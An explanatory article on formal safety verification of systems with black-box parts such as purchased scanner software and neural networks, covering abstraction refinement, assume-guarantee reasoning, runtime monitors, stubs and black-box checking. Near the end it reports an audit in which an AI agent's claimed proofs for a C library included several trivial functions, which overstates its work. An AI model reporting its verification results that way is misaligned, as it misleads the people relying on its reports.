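# Safety analysis with formal abstractions when a system contains black-box components

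## What a formal abstraction is and what it requires

The purpose of safety analysis is to determine, before a system goes into use, whether it can harm someone. Some methods do this by proof. The analyst writes a formal abstraction, which is a simplified mathematical model of the system, and a computer checks every behaviour of the model. If none is harmful, and the model covers everything the system can do, then the system is safe too. Chip designers and software verifiers have long used these methods.

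The method is harder to apply when the system has a black-box component, which is a part that anyone can run and observe but whose behaviour nobody can predict by reasoning about its internals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The model is usually unknown for software from an outside supplier and too complex for a large neural network. Engineers often use simulation for such systems, running an executable model many times and recording what happens. Whether proof is still possible depends on what information it requires about each part, which is easiest to see in a small case.

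### A robot cell

In a factory cell, a worker carries parts to a robot arm. The worker walks at 1.6 m/s, and the arm takes 0.5 s to stop after it receives a stop command. A laser scanner monitors a zone that extends 1.0 m beyond the arm's reach. Purchased software, supplied without source code, uses the scanner's readings to signal that something has entered the zone. A neural network then checks a camera image to tell people from delivery carts. The arm receives its stop command only when the software has reported an object and the network has classified it as a person. The arm restarts once the network no longer detects a person in the zone.

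The worker covers 0.8 m during the 0.5 s of braking. That leaves 0.2 m, or 0.125 s of walking, for the scanner software and the network to respond. If they take longer, a worker who keeps walking will reach the arm before it stops.

Machine-safety engineers do this calculation routinely. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on placing safeguards, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance needed between the point where a protective device triggers and the hazard zone so that the dangerous motion stops before any part of the body arrives. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the equipment maker Pilz, gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D + Z. K is the approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking, and T is the response time of the whole system, including the stop. D allows for how far a body part can get past the safeguard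 before triggering it, and Z allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty. The example sets D and Z to zero. The walking speed is also an assumption, since the ISO standard does not cover running, jumping or falling.

The neural network in the example also has a real counterpart. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods …*, tried four kinds of network for locating people near a robot arm. By their figures, a person walks less than 1.4 m between the camera capturing an image and the robot slowing down, so the example's 1.0 m is tight but not unrealistic. The recognition method they investigated failed to identify a human body at all in certain poses. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

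### States, transitions and the reachable set

A state is a full description of the system at one moment. For the cell, it includes the worker's position, the arm's position and speed, whether the stop command has been sent, and the contents of the scanner software's memory. A transition is a pair of states where the system can go from the first to the second in one step. In this example, each step lasts 10 ms, and the worker moves at most 16 mm in that time.

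A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens. In the cell, the worker must never be within the arm's reach while the arm is moving. Such properties are convenient because a single concrete run can refute them, as Corso and colleagues note.

The reachable set contains all states the system can get into from its starting states. In principle, the analyst begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds every state one transition away until no new states appear. If the finished set contains no unsafe state, the property holds. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan explain in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* why this rarely works for machines that combine software with physical motion. Continuous motion has no natural single step, the sets soon become too complicated to store, and for most systems the process never finishes. For many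 classes of model, no algorithm can decide in general whether an unsafe state is reachable. The problem is decidable for models whose only continuous variables are clocks, for instance, but becomes undecidable if even one clock can pause.

The usual solution is an over-approximation, a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the reachable set doesn't either. If it does contain an unsafe state, the analyst has learned little, because the system may never reach that state.

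### Why a proof about the model holds for the system

An abstraction produces such a larger set by lumping states together. Let *h* be the function that assigns to each real state *s* the abstract state *h(s)* that covers it. The abstraction is sound if it meets these conditions:

- If *s* is a starting state of the system, *h(s)* is a starting state of the model.
- If the system can pass from *s* to *t*, the model has a transition from *h(s)* to *h(t)*.
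- If *s* is unsafe, *h(s)* counts as unsafe.

To prove this, suppose the system had a run *s₀, s₁, …, sₙ* from a starting state to an unsafe one. Then *h(s₀)* is a starting state of the model, the model has a transition from each *h(sᵢ)* to *h(sᵢ₊₁)*, and *h(sₙ)* counts as unsafe. So the model has a run to an unsafe state. If an exhaustive check of the model finds no such run, the system has none either.

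*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses the tightest version of this rule, called existential abstraction. The model has a transition from one abstract state to another exactly when at least one real state covered by the first has a transition to at least one covered by the second. Adding more transitions makes the model less precise but keeps it sound, whereas leaving out a required one invalidates the safety argument. The mapping from real states to abstract ones need not be a function. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) uses a simulation relation, which pairs real states with abstract ones so that the model can match whatever the system does.

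Only requirements on all runs carry over from the model to the cell. Suppose the factory also wants to know that the arm can always restart after a stop. A run that restarts the arm in the model may be one of the surplus runs, so finding it doesn't show that the arm in the cell can restart.

### Four abstract states for the cell

Here is a first attempt at the cell, with everything about distance and timing thrown away except what the safety property mentions.

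| Abstract state | Real states it covers | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Nobody in the zone | Clear, Approach, Stopped |
| Approach | Worker in the zone but out of the arm's reach, arm moving | Approach, Clear, Stopped, Danger |
| Stopped | Worker in the zone, arm at a standstill | Stopped, Clear |
| Danger | Worker within the arm's reach, arm moving | (unsafe) |

A computer or a reader can check this model completely in a moment. The run Clear, Approach, Danger leads to the unsafe state. The model must include the transition from Approach to Danger because Approach covers real states in which the worker is a centimetre from the arm's reach and the arm is at full speed. The cell may never enter those states. If the scanner software and the network always respond within 0.125 s, the run is a false alarm, meaning a behaviour that is unsafe in the abstraction but harmless in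 a more detailed model.

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj et al., 2022) deliberately leaves timing out of its model of a similar robot cell. In the model, a safety stop can occur only when a scanner zone is occupied, but the model doesn't specify how soon the stop follows. The analysis therefore has to consider every order of events, including the one in which the worker arrives before the stop. The paper then leaves it to simulation to determine which of these orders can happen.

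The table also contains a mistake. The arm restarts when the network no longer detects a person, but the table relies on the natural assumption that it restarts only after the worker has left, and so does not let Stopped lead to Approach or Danger. If the worker crouches beside the arm in a pose that the network fails to recognise, the arm starts moving with the worker next to it. Even an exhaustive check of the table would not find that run. It is a missed alarm, which is a behaviour that is safe in the abstraction, or missing from it, but unsafe in the more detailed model.

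A sound abstraction can produce false alarms but no missed ones, relative to the detailed model it abstracts. The 2003 journal version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke et al.) describes this as keeping the error one-sided. It contrasts this with under-approximation, which removes behaviour instead of adding it, so every violation found is real but some violations may be missed. A missed alarm therefore means that somebody left a transition the system has out of the model, usually without noticing.

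The factory can fix this fault by changing the cell so that the arm restarts only when the worker, who works there alone, presses a button outside the zone. The rest of the example assumes this change, which makes the table sound but doesn't remove the false alarm.

### Refining the model

The standard way to get rid of false alarms is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Clarke and colleagues start from a coarse model and repeat a loop:

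1. Check the abstract model exhaustively. If it has no run to an unsafe state, the system is safe and the work is done.
2. Otherwise take the abstract run to the unsafe state, called a counterexample, and replay it on the detailed system. If a real run matches it, report a real hazard.
3. If no real run matches, the counterexample is spurious. Split an abstract state so that this counterexample disappears, and return to the check.

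The replay works on sets of states. It starts with all real starting states that the first abstract state covers, computes every state the system can reach from them in one step, keeps those that the second abstract state covers, and continues this way along the run. If the set becomes empty, no real run matches the abstract one. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve real states grouped into four abstract states, 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. An abstract run passes through all four, but the replay stops at state 9, which has no transition into 10–12. State 7 has one, but the replay never reaches state 7. The abstract run exists only because the abstraction merges states 7 and 9, so the refined model must separate them. State 8 doesn't affect this run and can go with either.

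In the robot cell, the replay of Clear, Approach, Danger stops just as quickly. One step after crossing the line, the worker is at most 16 mm inside the zone and cannot come within the arm's reach in a single step. Approach therefore has to be split to separate the states just inside the line from those close to danger. Comparing times is a better way to do this than using distance alone. A state is Recoverable if the arm needs less time to stop (the full 0.5 s if no command has been sent) than the worker needs to reach the arm at 1.6 m/s. Otherwise, it is Too Late.

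Once the stop command is out, each step reduces the arm's remaining time by 10 ms and the worker's by at most 10 ms, so a Recoverable state stays Recoverable until the arm has stopped. Before the command is out, the state can change from Recoverable to Too Late if the worker passes the 0.8 m mark. The cell's safety now depends only on ruling out this transition. Splitting the states again by the time since the worker crossed the line removes the transition, provided the analyst can show that the stop command always goes out within 0.125 s of the crossing.

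On a finite system the loop must end, though not necessarily soon, because each split makes the lumps smaller and a lump cannot have fewer than one state. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest adequate split, which keeps the model smallest, is NP-hard, so no efficient method for it is known or expected. They used a faster rule that gives good splits instead. Their main test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, the circuit's one-bit memory cells. Two other state-of-the-art checkers failed on the design. The refinement program abstracted 144 variables, needed three rounds of refinement, and found a previously unknown bug.

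The loop is still in use. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* reports that most abstraction-based algorithms use it, and *Bottoms Up for CHCs* (2024) uses it to verify ordinary software. Results are more mixed for machines with continuous motion. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report that good criteria for splitting are often hard to find, and that the loop may generate so many of them that the model takes too much computation to check.

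### Where the proof needs to see inside

Fujitsu's engineers had the complete design of their chip. When a system contains a black-box component, some steps of the loop still work, because checking the abstract model and adding a transition as a precaution require no knowledge of any component.

Leaving a transition out does require such knowledge, because the analyst must know that nothing the component might do can take a real state covered by the first abstract state into the second. One observed run can show that a transition belongs in the model, but even a million runs without it don't justify leaving it out. Replaying a counterexample on the component is similarly one-sided. If the counterexample happens, the hazard is real. If it doesn't, the cause may be the particular inputs chosen. Only a computation over whole sets of states, which requires the component's transitions, can establish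 that the counterexample is spurious. Splitting an abstract state is also harder when the difference between two real states lies in memory that only the supplier can read.

Components can be opaque in different ways, and the differences matter because they block different parts of the argument.

The analyst has no source code for the scanner software and so cannot compute its transitions. Every transition that depends on the software therefore has to stay in the model, and the analyst cannot prove a counterexample spurious by replaying it through the software. But the analyst does know that the software takes in distance readings and should send a signal within a set number of milliseconds of an interruption. The analyst can state this behavior as an assumption and prove the rest of the cell safe on condition that it holds.

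The factory may well have all the neural network's weights, the numbers that fix how the network turns an input into an output. With these, the analyst can in principle compute exactly what the network does, but it is hard to do this for a whole set of inputs at once. Corso and colleagues observe that analysts have verified properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this and end up being treated as black boxes. Nobody understands what the weights mean, so nobody can use them to find a helpful split, as we used knowledge of braking to find Recoverable and Too Late.

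Even if the network were small enough, its input would still be a camera image. To remove a transition, the analyst must show that the network responds correctly to every image the camera could deliver with a worker at, say, 0.9 m. Nobody can describe that set, which varies with clothing, posture and light. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that colour images of only 224 by 224 pixels allow about 10 to the power 362,000 possible inputs. Including all of them in the model would be sound but almost useless, because nearly all are noise that no camera will ever record, and on some of them the network will surely miss a person who is there. The blocked step here is showing that the modelled inputs cover the real ones without including so many others that the proof fails.

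The last kind of opacity is the lack of any statement of what the component should do, since "detect people" is not a condition on pixels. An analyst can still state the safety property of the whole cell, because it involves only distance and motion, but can't divide the work into a proof that the cell is safe if the network does its job and a separate check that the network does it. Hsieh proposes treating the camera and the network as one component. Its input is then the worker's true position, and its task is easy to state: report a person whenever one is in the zone. The specification no longer refers to images, but the enlarged component's behavior still depends on them, as well as on the lighting and the worker's clothes, so it is harder to reason about than the network alone.

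Hsieh also sets out the whole argument as a tree. Its first premises are that the parts of the system that can be reasoned about formally preserve an invariant (a condition that stays true once it is true), that a model of everything else preserves it too, and that the invariant excludes the unsafe states. In the robot cell, the invariant is that the worker is never in Too Late, and the model of everything else includes a guarantee of a stop command within 0.125 s. These premises can all be proved without looking inside any black box. The difficulties lie in the remaining premise, that the real components, in their real surroundings, do nothing that the model does not allow. Any proof about a system with a black-box component is only as good as the support for this premise. Hsieh considers it often intractable to prove rigorously and estimates from samples how far it holds.

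### Simulation and the price of detail

Simulation needs no such premise, because it isn't meant to cover everything. Falsification uses simulation to search for starting conditions and inputs that lead the system to break the safety requirement. The search may pick inputs at random or use a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which devotes more runs to branches that have scored well. A run that breaks the requirement is a counterexample that analysts can inspect. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call a search that finds no counterexample inconclusive, and they say the same of a failed search for a proof. Corso and colleagues add that confidence in the system grows with further sampling. It can grow very slowly when failures are rare. Hsieh cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover about 8.8 billion miles to show that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million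 miles.

Huck and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Analysts can often check every state of a formal model, but to keep that check feasible they tend to leave out the shape of the arm and the force of a collision. A simulator can include both, but each run then takes so much computing time that analysts can't run every case. They can add only a limited amount of physics to the formal model. In Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's survey, tools for computing reachable sets handled millions of variables when the equations of motion were linear, but only a few tens when they were nonlinear.

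A simulator is also an abstraction, and Huck and colleagues warn that its behavior can differ from the real machine's, just as a formal model's can differ from the simulator's. When an analyst dismisses an alarm as false because the simulated arm stopped in time, that judgment depends on the simulated braking distance. If the simulated worker never walks faster than 1.6 m/s, even a large number of runs can't show what happens when a worker walks faster.

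## Letting an unknown component do anything, then adding assumptions

An analyst who knows nothing about a black-box component can model it as able to produce any output at any time, or no output at all. The model then covers everything the real component could do. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, call this model the "most general environment". It can take any action at the interface, in any order, and can refuse any service the rest of the system requests.

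In the robot cell, the stand-in replaces the scanner software and the neural network together. At each 10 ms step it either sends the stop command or doesn't. This covers every program the supplier could ship and every set of weights the network could have, so the abstraction is sound. But it also covers a detector that never sends the command, so the worker can walk up to a moving arm, and the check finds the run Clear, Approach, Danger again. This time neither refinement nor a larger zone can remove the run, because the model allows a detector that never sends the command.

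Even this stand-in relies on the assumption that the component affects the rest of the system only through the interface. If the scanner software runs on the same computer as the arm's controller, it might overwrite the controller's memory or use so much processor time that the arm takes longer than 0.5 s to stop. A model in which the software only sends or withholds a command omits both behaviours.

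The check is still worth running first. If the cell had a fence and a gate that cut the arm's power, the check would pass, and the factory could replace the software and the network without redoing the proof. If the check fails, safety depends on the component, and the next step is to find the situations in which it does. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) does this for a car's emergency braking system by comparing two extreme stand-ins for the image classifier, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. The real classifier's mistakes could matter in situations where one stand-in gives a safe run and the other an unsafe one, so the search for misclassified images concentrates on those. For the cell, these situations would include a worker who walks straight to the arm but not one who steps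 into the zone and turns back.

Dreossi and colleagues are looking for failures, and two extremes are enough to guide that search. Those extremes wouldn't be enough to prove safety, because an unknown classifier might be right on some images and wrong on others, and that may be more dangerous than being wrong on every image.

### What the rest of the cell needs

The analyst can ask which components the cell would be safe with, rather than whether it is safe with a particular one. Suppose the factory widens the scanner's zone from 1.0 m to 2.0 m. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s then takes 2.0/1.6 = 1.25 s to come within the arm's reach, and the arm needs 0.5 s of that to stop. The stop command must therefore go out within 0.75 s of the worker entering the zone, compared with 0.125 s for the smaller zone.

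This is a much weaker requirement than recognising people correctly. False detections never violate it, although they reduce production. A single correct detection is enough, because the arm stays stopped until the worker presses the button. At 20 images a second, the network receives about 15 in 0.75 s and can miss the worker in most of them, provided it gets one right early enough to leave time for processing.

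The deadline is also stricter than necessary. A worker who pauses 1.5 m from the arm's reach uses up time without getting closer. The stop command only has to go out before the worker is within 0.8 m, the distance covered during braking. This distance condition is equivalent to the deadline for someone who walks straight in at full speed. It gives the detector more time for anyone slower, but checking it requires knowing where the worker is.

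Assume-guarantee reasoning turns this into a proof in two parts. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system containing M that satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. Their rule is:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

In the cell, M₁ consists of the worker, the arm and its controller. M₂ consists of the scanner software, the camera and the network. P is the safety property, and A is the 0.75 s deadline. "True" means that the claim needs no assumption, and the double bar means that the two parts run together.

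### Computing the weakest assumption

Developers used to find A by trial and error. They checked the known part against the most general environment, looked at the counterexample, and if it was unrealistic added a restriction that excluded it. If they restrict too much, they may reject a component that would have been safe. Giannakopoulou and colleagues automated the process and made it exact. Their algorithm returns one of three answers: the known part is safe with any component, it is unsafe with every component, or it is safe with exactly those that satisfy a certain assumption. The last of these is the weakest assumption, because it excludes no component with which the system would be safe. The algorithm works as follows:

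1. Combine the model of the known part with the safety property, so that every violation leads to an error state. Hide the known part's internal moves.
2. Work backwards from the error. If the known part can get from some state to the error by its own moves, treat that state as an error too. In the cell, this turns every Too Late state into an error.
3. Treat a sequence of the component's actions as an error if it could lead to one, even if it could also end safely. The component has no way to make sure of the safe ending.
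4. Permit every sequence that the known part never takes up, since it can do no harm, and delete the error state. What remains is the assumption.

The 2002 paper illustrates this with a program that shares a variable with its surroundings and always takes a lock before using it. The program fails when checked against the most general environment, because something else might use the variable without taking the lock. The algorithm returns the condition that everything else must also take the lock before using the variable. A programmer might have guessed this condition, but the method is more useful when the condition is harder to guess.

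### An aircraft steered by a neural network

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera picture and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. A controller then chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Boeing, the industrial partner, supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading within 35 degrees.

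The researchers put the controller and the aircraft's motion into one part and the camera and network into the other. In the simplest version, they divided distance and heading into three intervals each, giving nine possible estimates. They first assumed perfect estimates and found no violation, so the controller itself was sound. Then they let the estimates take any value, whatever the aircraft's true position, and computed the weakest assumption. They had to make one change to the 2002 algorithm. The network reads the true position but cannot change it, so the assumption must not prevent an accident by blocking that reading.

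One of the resulting requirements covers an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees further right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, so the requirement accepts all three, even though two of them are wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such conditions to help set requirements for the network.

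The assumptions were much smaller than the models. The simplest model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and its assumption, stated in terms of the estimates alone, had 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, which a laptop computed in about 82 seconds. The size of the network made no difference, because the algorithm does not analyze the network. Increasing the number of distance intervals from 51 to 101 raised the time from 2.9 seconds to 81.5. The paper predicts that the number of states will explode in more complicated systems, as is usual in model checking.

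### Who shows that the component complies?

This proves only the first half of the rule. The other half is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally, for the same reasons as in the robot cell. Without that proof, the result gives a condition under which the aircraft would be safe but doesn't establish that it is safe.

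Some violations of the assumption are to be expected. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The assumption tolerates some wrong estimates, but Watson and colleagues point out that once the network violates it, this kind of analysis can't determine how safe the system still is.

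Researchers often don't state what they assume about perception, so readers can't test those assumptions. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical motion. They labeled the assumptions by subject, and 53.8% of the labels concerned the model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though many of the systems used them and safety was the most common guarantee.

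If the assumption is explicit, engineers can test the component against it, as Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu propose in *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, or estimate from samples how often it holds. Neither method proves that the assumption holds. The remaining option is to enforce it with extra equipment that monitors the component and intervenes before a violation can do damage.

### Monitors, fallback controllers and envelopes

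The simplest such equipment is a runtime monitor that stops the system. In the cell, a separate circuit could read the scanner's raw signal, start a timer when something crosses the 2.0 m line, and send the stop command if the network has produced no output by the deadline. If the circuit's own delay fits into the 0.75 s, this guarantees an output or a stop in time, whatever the supplier's software does.

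The timer doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is right. If the network mistakes a crouching worker for a cart after 0.2 s, the answer has arrived before the deadline and the arm keeps moving. To rule that out, the circuit would have to stop the arm for anything still in the zone at the deadline, including every slow cart. The cell would then be safe even if the unrestricted stand-in replaced the network, but there would be little reason to have a network.

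A more flexible design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to provide a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety, so it doesn't have to do the same job as the high-performance one. In the cell, it could just brake.

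The hard part is the switching rule, which engineers must design separately for each system. The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still recover. In the cell, this means switching before the state becomes Too Late, with a margin for any delay in switching.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives such a rule from a proof about a control envelope, which describes all the choices a controller may safely make. In the paper's running example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, but it permits zero acceleration, or another value within the car's limits, only when the distance and speed satisfy certain conditions. The proof, written in a logic for continuous motion, shows that the following car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip, if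 it stays within the envelope and makes a new choice at least every *T* seconds. An existing method, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula for checking whether a proposed acceleration is allowed at the current distance and speed.

A monitor can use the formula to check a black-box controller while the car is driving, and brake fully if the check fails. Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, instead proves before the car drives that a network satisfies the formula for every input in the relevant range. The safety proof then applies to the network without a monitor, but the method requires the network's weights. In either case, the proof covers only what the envelope's model covers, and in this example's model the car in front never brakes.

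### What enforcement costs

The most obvious drawback is that the system can stop needlessly. Păsăreanu and colleagues used their assumption as a monitor that aborts the taxiing run when the network violates it. They modelled the network's errors from its results on 11,108 images and confirmed that the monitored system never violated the two safety properties. But the probability that the monitor would abort the run approached 1 as runs got longer. It rose more slowly for a more accurate version of the network, so with the monitor in place, accuracy still matters for keeping the aircraft moving rather than for safety.

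In a Simplex design, the number of needless interventions depends on how much the engineers can prove about the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the untrusted controller can operate freely only inside the region from which the safe controller provably recovers. If the arm stops in 0.5 s but the factory could prove only that it stops within 0.8 s, the monitor would have to brake with the worker 1.28 m away instead of 0.8 m. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by switching among several safe controllers, and their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults. They note that the main alternative is safety filters, which correct commands by solving an optimisation problem as the machine runs and can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth.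 *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks.

The fallback itself must also be safe. A stationary robot arm usually is, but an aircraft can stop only on the ground, such as on a taxiway, and not in the air. Braking is safe only if it starts early enough and the brakes work as modeled. The proof now depends on the brakes, the monitor and the monitor's sensors instead of the network.

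Those sensors are often the weakest point, because many assumptions refer to things that no part of the running system can observe. TaxiNet's full assumption compares its estimates with the aircraft's true position, but the aircraft has a network because its true position is unknown. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed the other version, which refers only to the estimates, and used that for the monitor. It is stricter, and it works only because their model has a known starting position and the modelled aircraft moves exactly as commanded, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the commands that the estimates produce. If a real aircraft drifted in the wind, its true position would gradually diverge from the calculated one, and the monitor could not detect the difference.

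In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define, for each true state, the set of outputs that the perception system may produce without endangering the vehicle. At run time, they infer from the output all the states that could have produced it, then control the vehicle as if it were in the riskiest one. They tested this on simulated vision-based cruise control in rain, fog and other conditions, in 45 scenarios that had been unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average, a small delay compared with a monitor that eventually stops everything. The method doesn't guarantee safety, however, because the possible states are learned from data. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the learned sets didn't match what the perception system really did.

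### Stubs for missing code

People who verify software have the same problem when a program calls a function whose code they don't have or their tool can't handle. They usually write a stub, a short replacement for the function. For example, *Klever* (2023), a framework for verifying C programs, includes a handwritten model of the Linux kernel's function for allocating memory. The model chooses arbitrarily between two paths, so the verifier has to follow both.

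An unrestricted stub for a function returns any value of the right type and puts arbitrary values in all the memory the function might change. This is often too pessimistic, so the analyst restricts what the stub can do. The developers of Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, needed to check a limit on how much data a machine can transfer per second. *Kani* (2026) reports that they replaced the system clock with a stub that returns any time no earlier than the last one. Kani, a verifier for the Rust programming language, then found a rounding error that let a machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Tests and random inputs had missed the error because it depended on timing below a millisecond. The stub assumes that the clock never runs backwards, so the analysis does not cover a clock that does.

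A stub that leaves out something the real function does makes the proof unsound. Suppose the cell's scanner software came as a function that returns the distance to the nearest object, and the control program stops the arm when the distance is between 0 and 2.0 m. The analyst writes a stub that returns any distance from 0 to 10 m, and the verifier proves that the program always stops the arm for an object in the zone. But the real function returns −1 when the lens is dirty, and the program ignores −1. The proof holds for the program with the stub, but the worker can still walk into a moving arm. Kani would not catch this, because it checks only that the stub has the same types as the original and leaves the user to ensure that the stub covers the real function's behavior.

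Leaving a function out can have the same effect. In an example from *Checking the HAL Interface Specification Continuously, Right from the Start* (2025), a program receives a message through a hardware function and replies to it. Without a model of the function that reads the message, the memory for the message never changes, so the verifier never reaches or checks the code that sends the reply. The paper recommends testing whether the verifier can reach every hardware call. If it can't, the stand-in is too narrow. A wide enough stand-in passes this test, but a wrong one, such as the distance stub above, may also pass.

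The unknown part can also be the code that calls the function. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a library that reads from a stored block of data. A machine-checked proof showed that a small program using the library never crashed on any input up to 64 MB. But that program read from the block only once, starting at the beginning, so the proof did not cover other ways of using the library. The library limits each read to the size of the whole block instead of what is left of it. With a block of 100 bytes, a first read of 64 bytes is fine, but a second read of the same size would run 28 bytes past the end.

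Such mistakes also occur in professional work. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used other tools to re-examine Amazon's proofs for a widely used C library. It found no new bugs in the library but several errors in the specifications around it, and the report led Amazon to review its existing proofs and fix many similar errors. Automation doesn't remove the need for this kind of review. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) audited an AI agent's attempt to verify a library of 25 functions. The agent had proved 11 of them, but four of these only returned an error code and five only passed a call on to outside code. The audit did not check whether the outside code behaved as the agent had assumed.

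Stubs can also make real faults harder to find. *Decalage* (2026) describes checking AI-generated programs with ESBMC, a verifier that replaces the C++ standard library with simplified models. In one round, the paper places 179 of 224 violations inside those models rather than in the generated code, and sets them aside. A more detailed stand-in doesn't always help, because the verifier has to analyse the detail. When *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gave verifiers full code for mathematical functions, two tools solved many more problems and several others solved fewer.

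When the function's source code is available, a contract is safer than a stub. The developer writes a contract stating what the function requires and what it then guarantees, and Kani checks it against the code before using it in the function's place. Kani cannot check a contract for purchased software that comes without source code, so the analyst has to write a stub based on the documentation and on observations of the software running.

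## Learning a model of third-party software from its inputs and outputs

An analyst who writes a stub for purchased software has to guess how the software behaves. The alternative is to run the software many times and have a program build a model from its responses. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) combined this learning with an exhaustive check of the learned model and systematic tests of the model against the software. They had in mind a buyer who must run acceptance tests on a system without seeing its design.

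The factory is in that position with its scanner software. It also lacks half of its assume-guarantee argument because it has not shown that the software meets the assumption. Black-box checking can test the software against that assumption as it would against any other requirement.

The learned model is a finite automaton: it has a limited number of states, and in each state every input leads to one output and one next state. The method repeats four steps:

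1. Reset the software, send it a sequence of inputs and record the outputs. Repeat this with other sequences until the results fit together into an automaton. The standard algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, treats two input histories as the same state as long as the software responds alike to everything tried after them.
2. Check the automaton exhaustively against the requirement.
3. If the automaton has a run that breaks the requirement, replay that run on the software. If the software does the same, the fault is real and the search is over. If it doesn't, the automaton is wrong, and the run goes back to step 1 as new evidence.
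4. If the automaton has no such run, test whether it matches the software. Assume at first that the software has no more states than the automaton, then allow one more state at a time, up to a bound *n*. Any difference goes back to step 1. If the tests reach *n* without finding one, the software meets the requirement.

Suppose the scanner software has three inputs: a reading with an object in the zone, a reading without one, and a press of a self-test button. The analyst requires it to signal an object by the third consecutive reading that shows one. In the first queries, an object reading produces a signal straight after a reset but not after a button press. The software must therefore have at least two states, which we can call Watching and Testing. In Testing, an object reading produces no signal and seems to leave the state unchanged, so the automaton stays in Testing. An empty reading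 takes it back to Watching.

The model checker now finds a run with a button press and three object readings but no signal. Nobody has tried this sequence on the real software yet, because the queries stopped at two object readings after the button press. If the software also gives no signal on the third reading, the analyst has found a fault. If it does give one, the learning program must split Testing to count the readings since the button press.

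The loop resembles the refinement loop for abstractions, but the learned automaton isn't sound from the start. It is based on a limited number of observations, so it can produce missed alarms as well as false ones. Even if it satisfies the requirement, that proves nothing until step 4 is complete.

### What the method assumes

If step 4 does reach *n*, the result is a proof, but only under these assumptions:

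- **Reliable reset.** The tester can always return the software to the same starting state. Scanner software that keeps a calibration value when it restarts would violate this.
- **Determinism.** The same input in the same state always has the same effect. Software that runs several tasks at once may respond differently depending on their timing. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, relax this assumption for the testing step, with test suites for nondeterministic automata.
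- **Known inputs.** The tester has a complete list of inputs and can see how the software responds to each. If the list leaves out a dirty lens, no query will reveal what the software does when the lens is dirty.
- **A bound on the number of states.** The software has at most *n* states. The bound may be too high but not too low.

The list of inputs must also be short, which rules out the neural network because every possible camera image would be a separate input. Even the scanner software receives distances rather than the words "object" and "empty", so testers put an adapter between it and the learning program. The adapter might send a distance of 1.5 m for every "object", in which case the tests would miss a fault that occurs only at 0.3 m.

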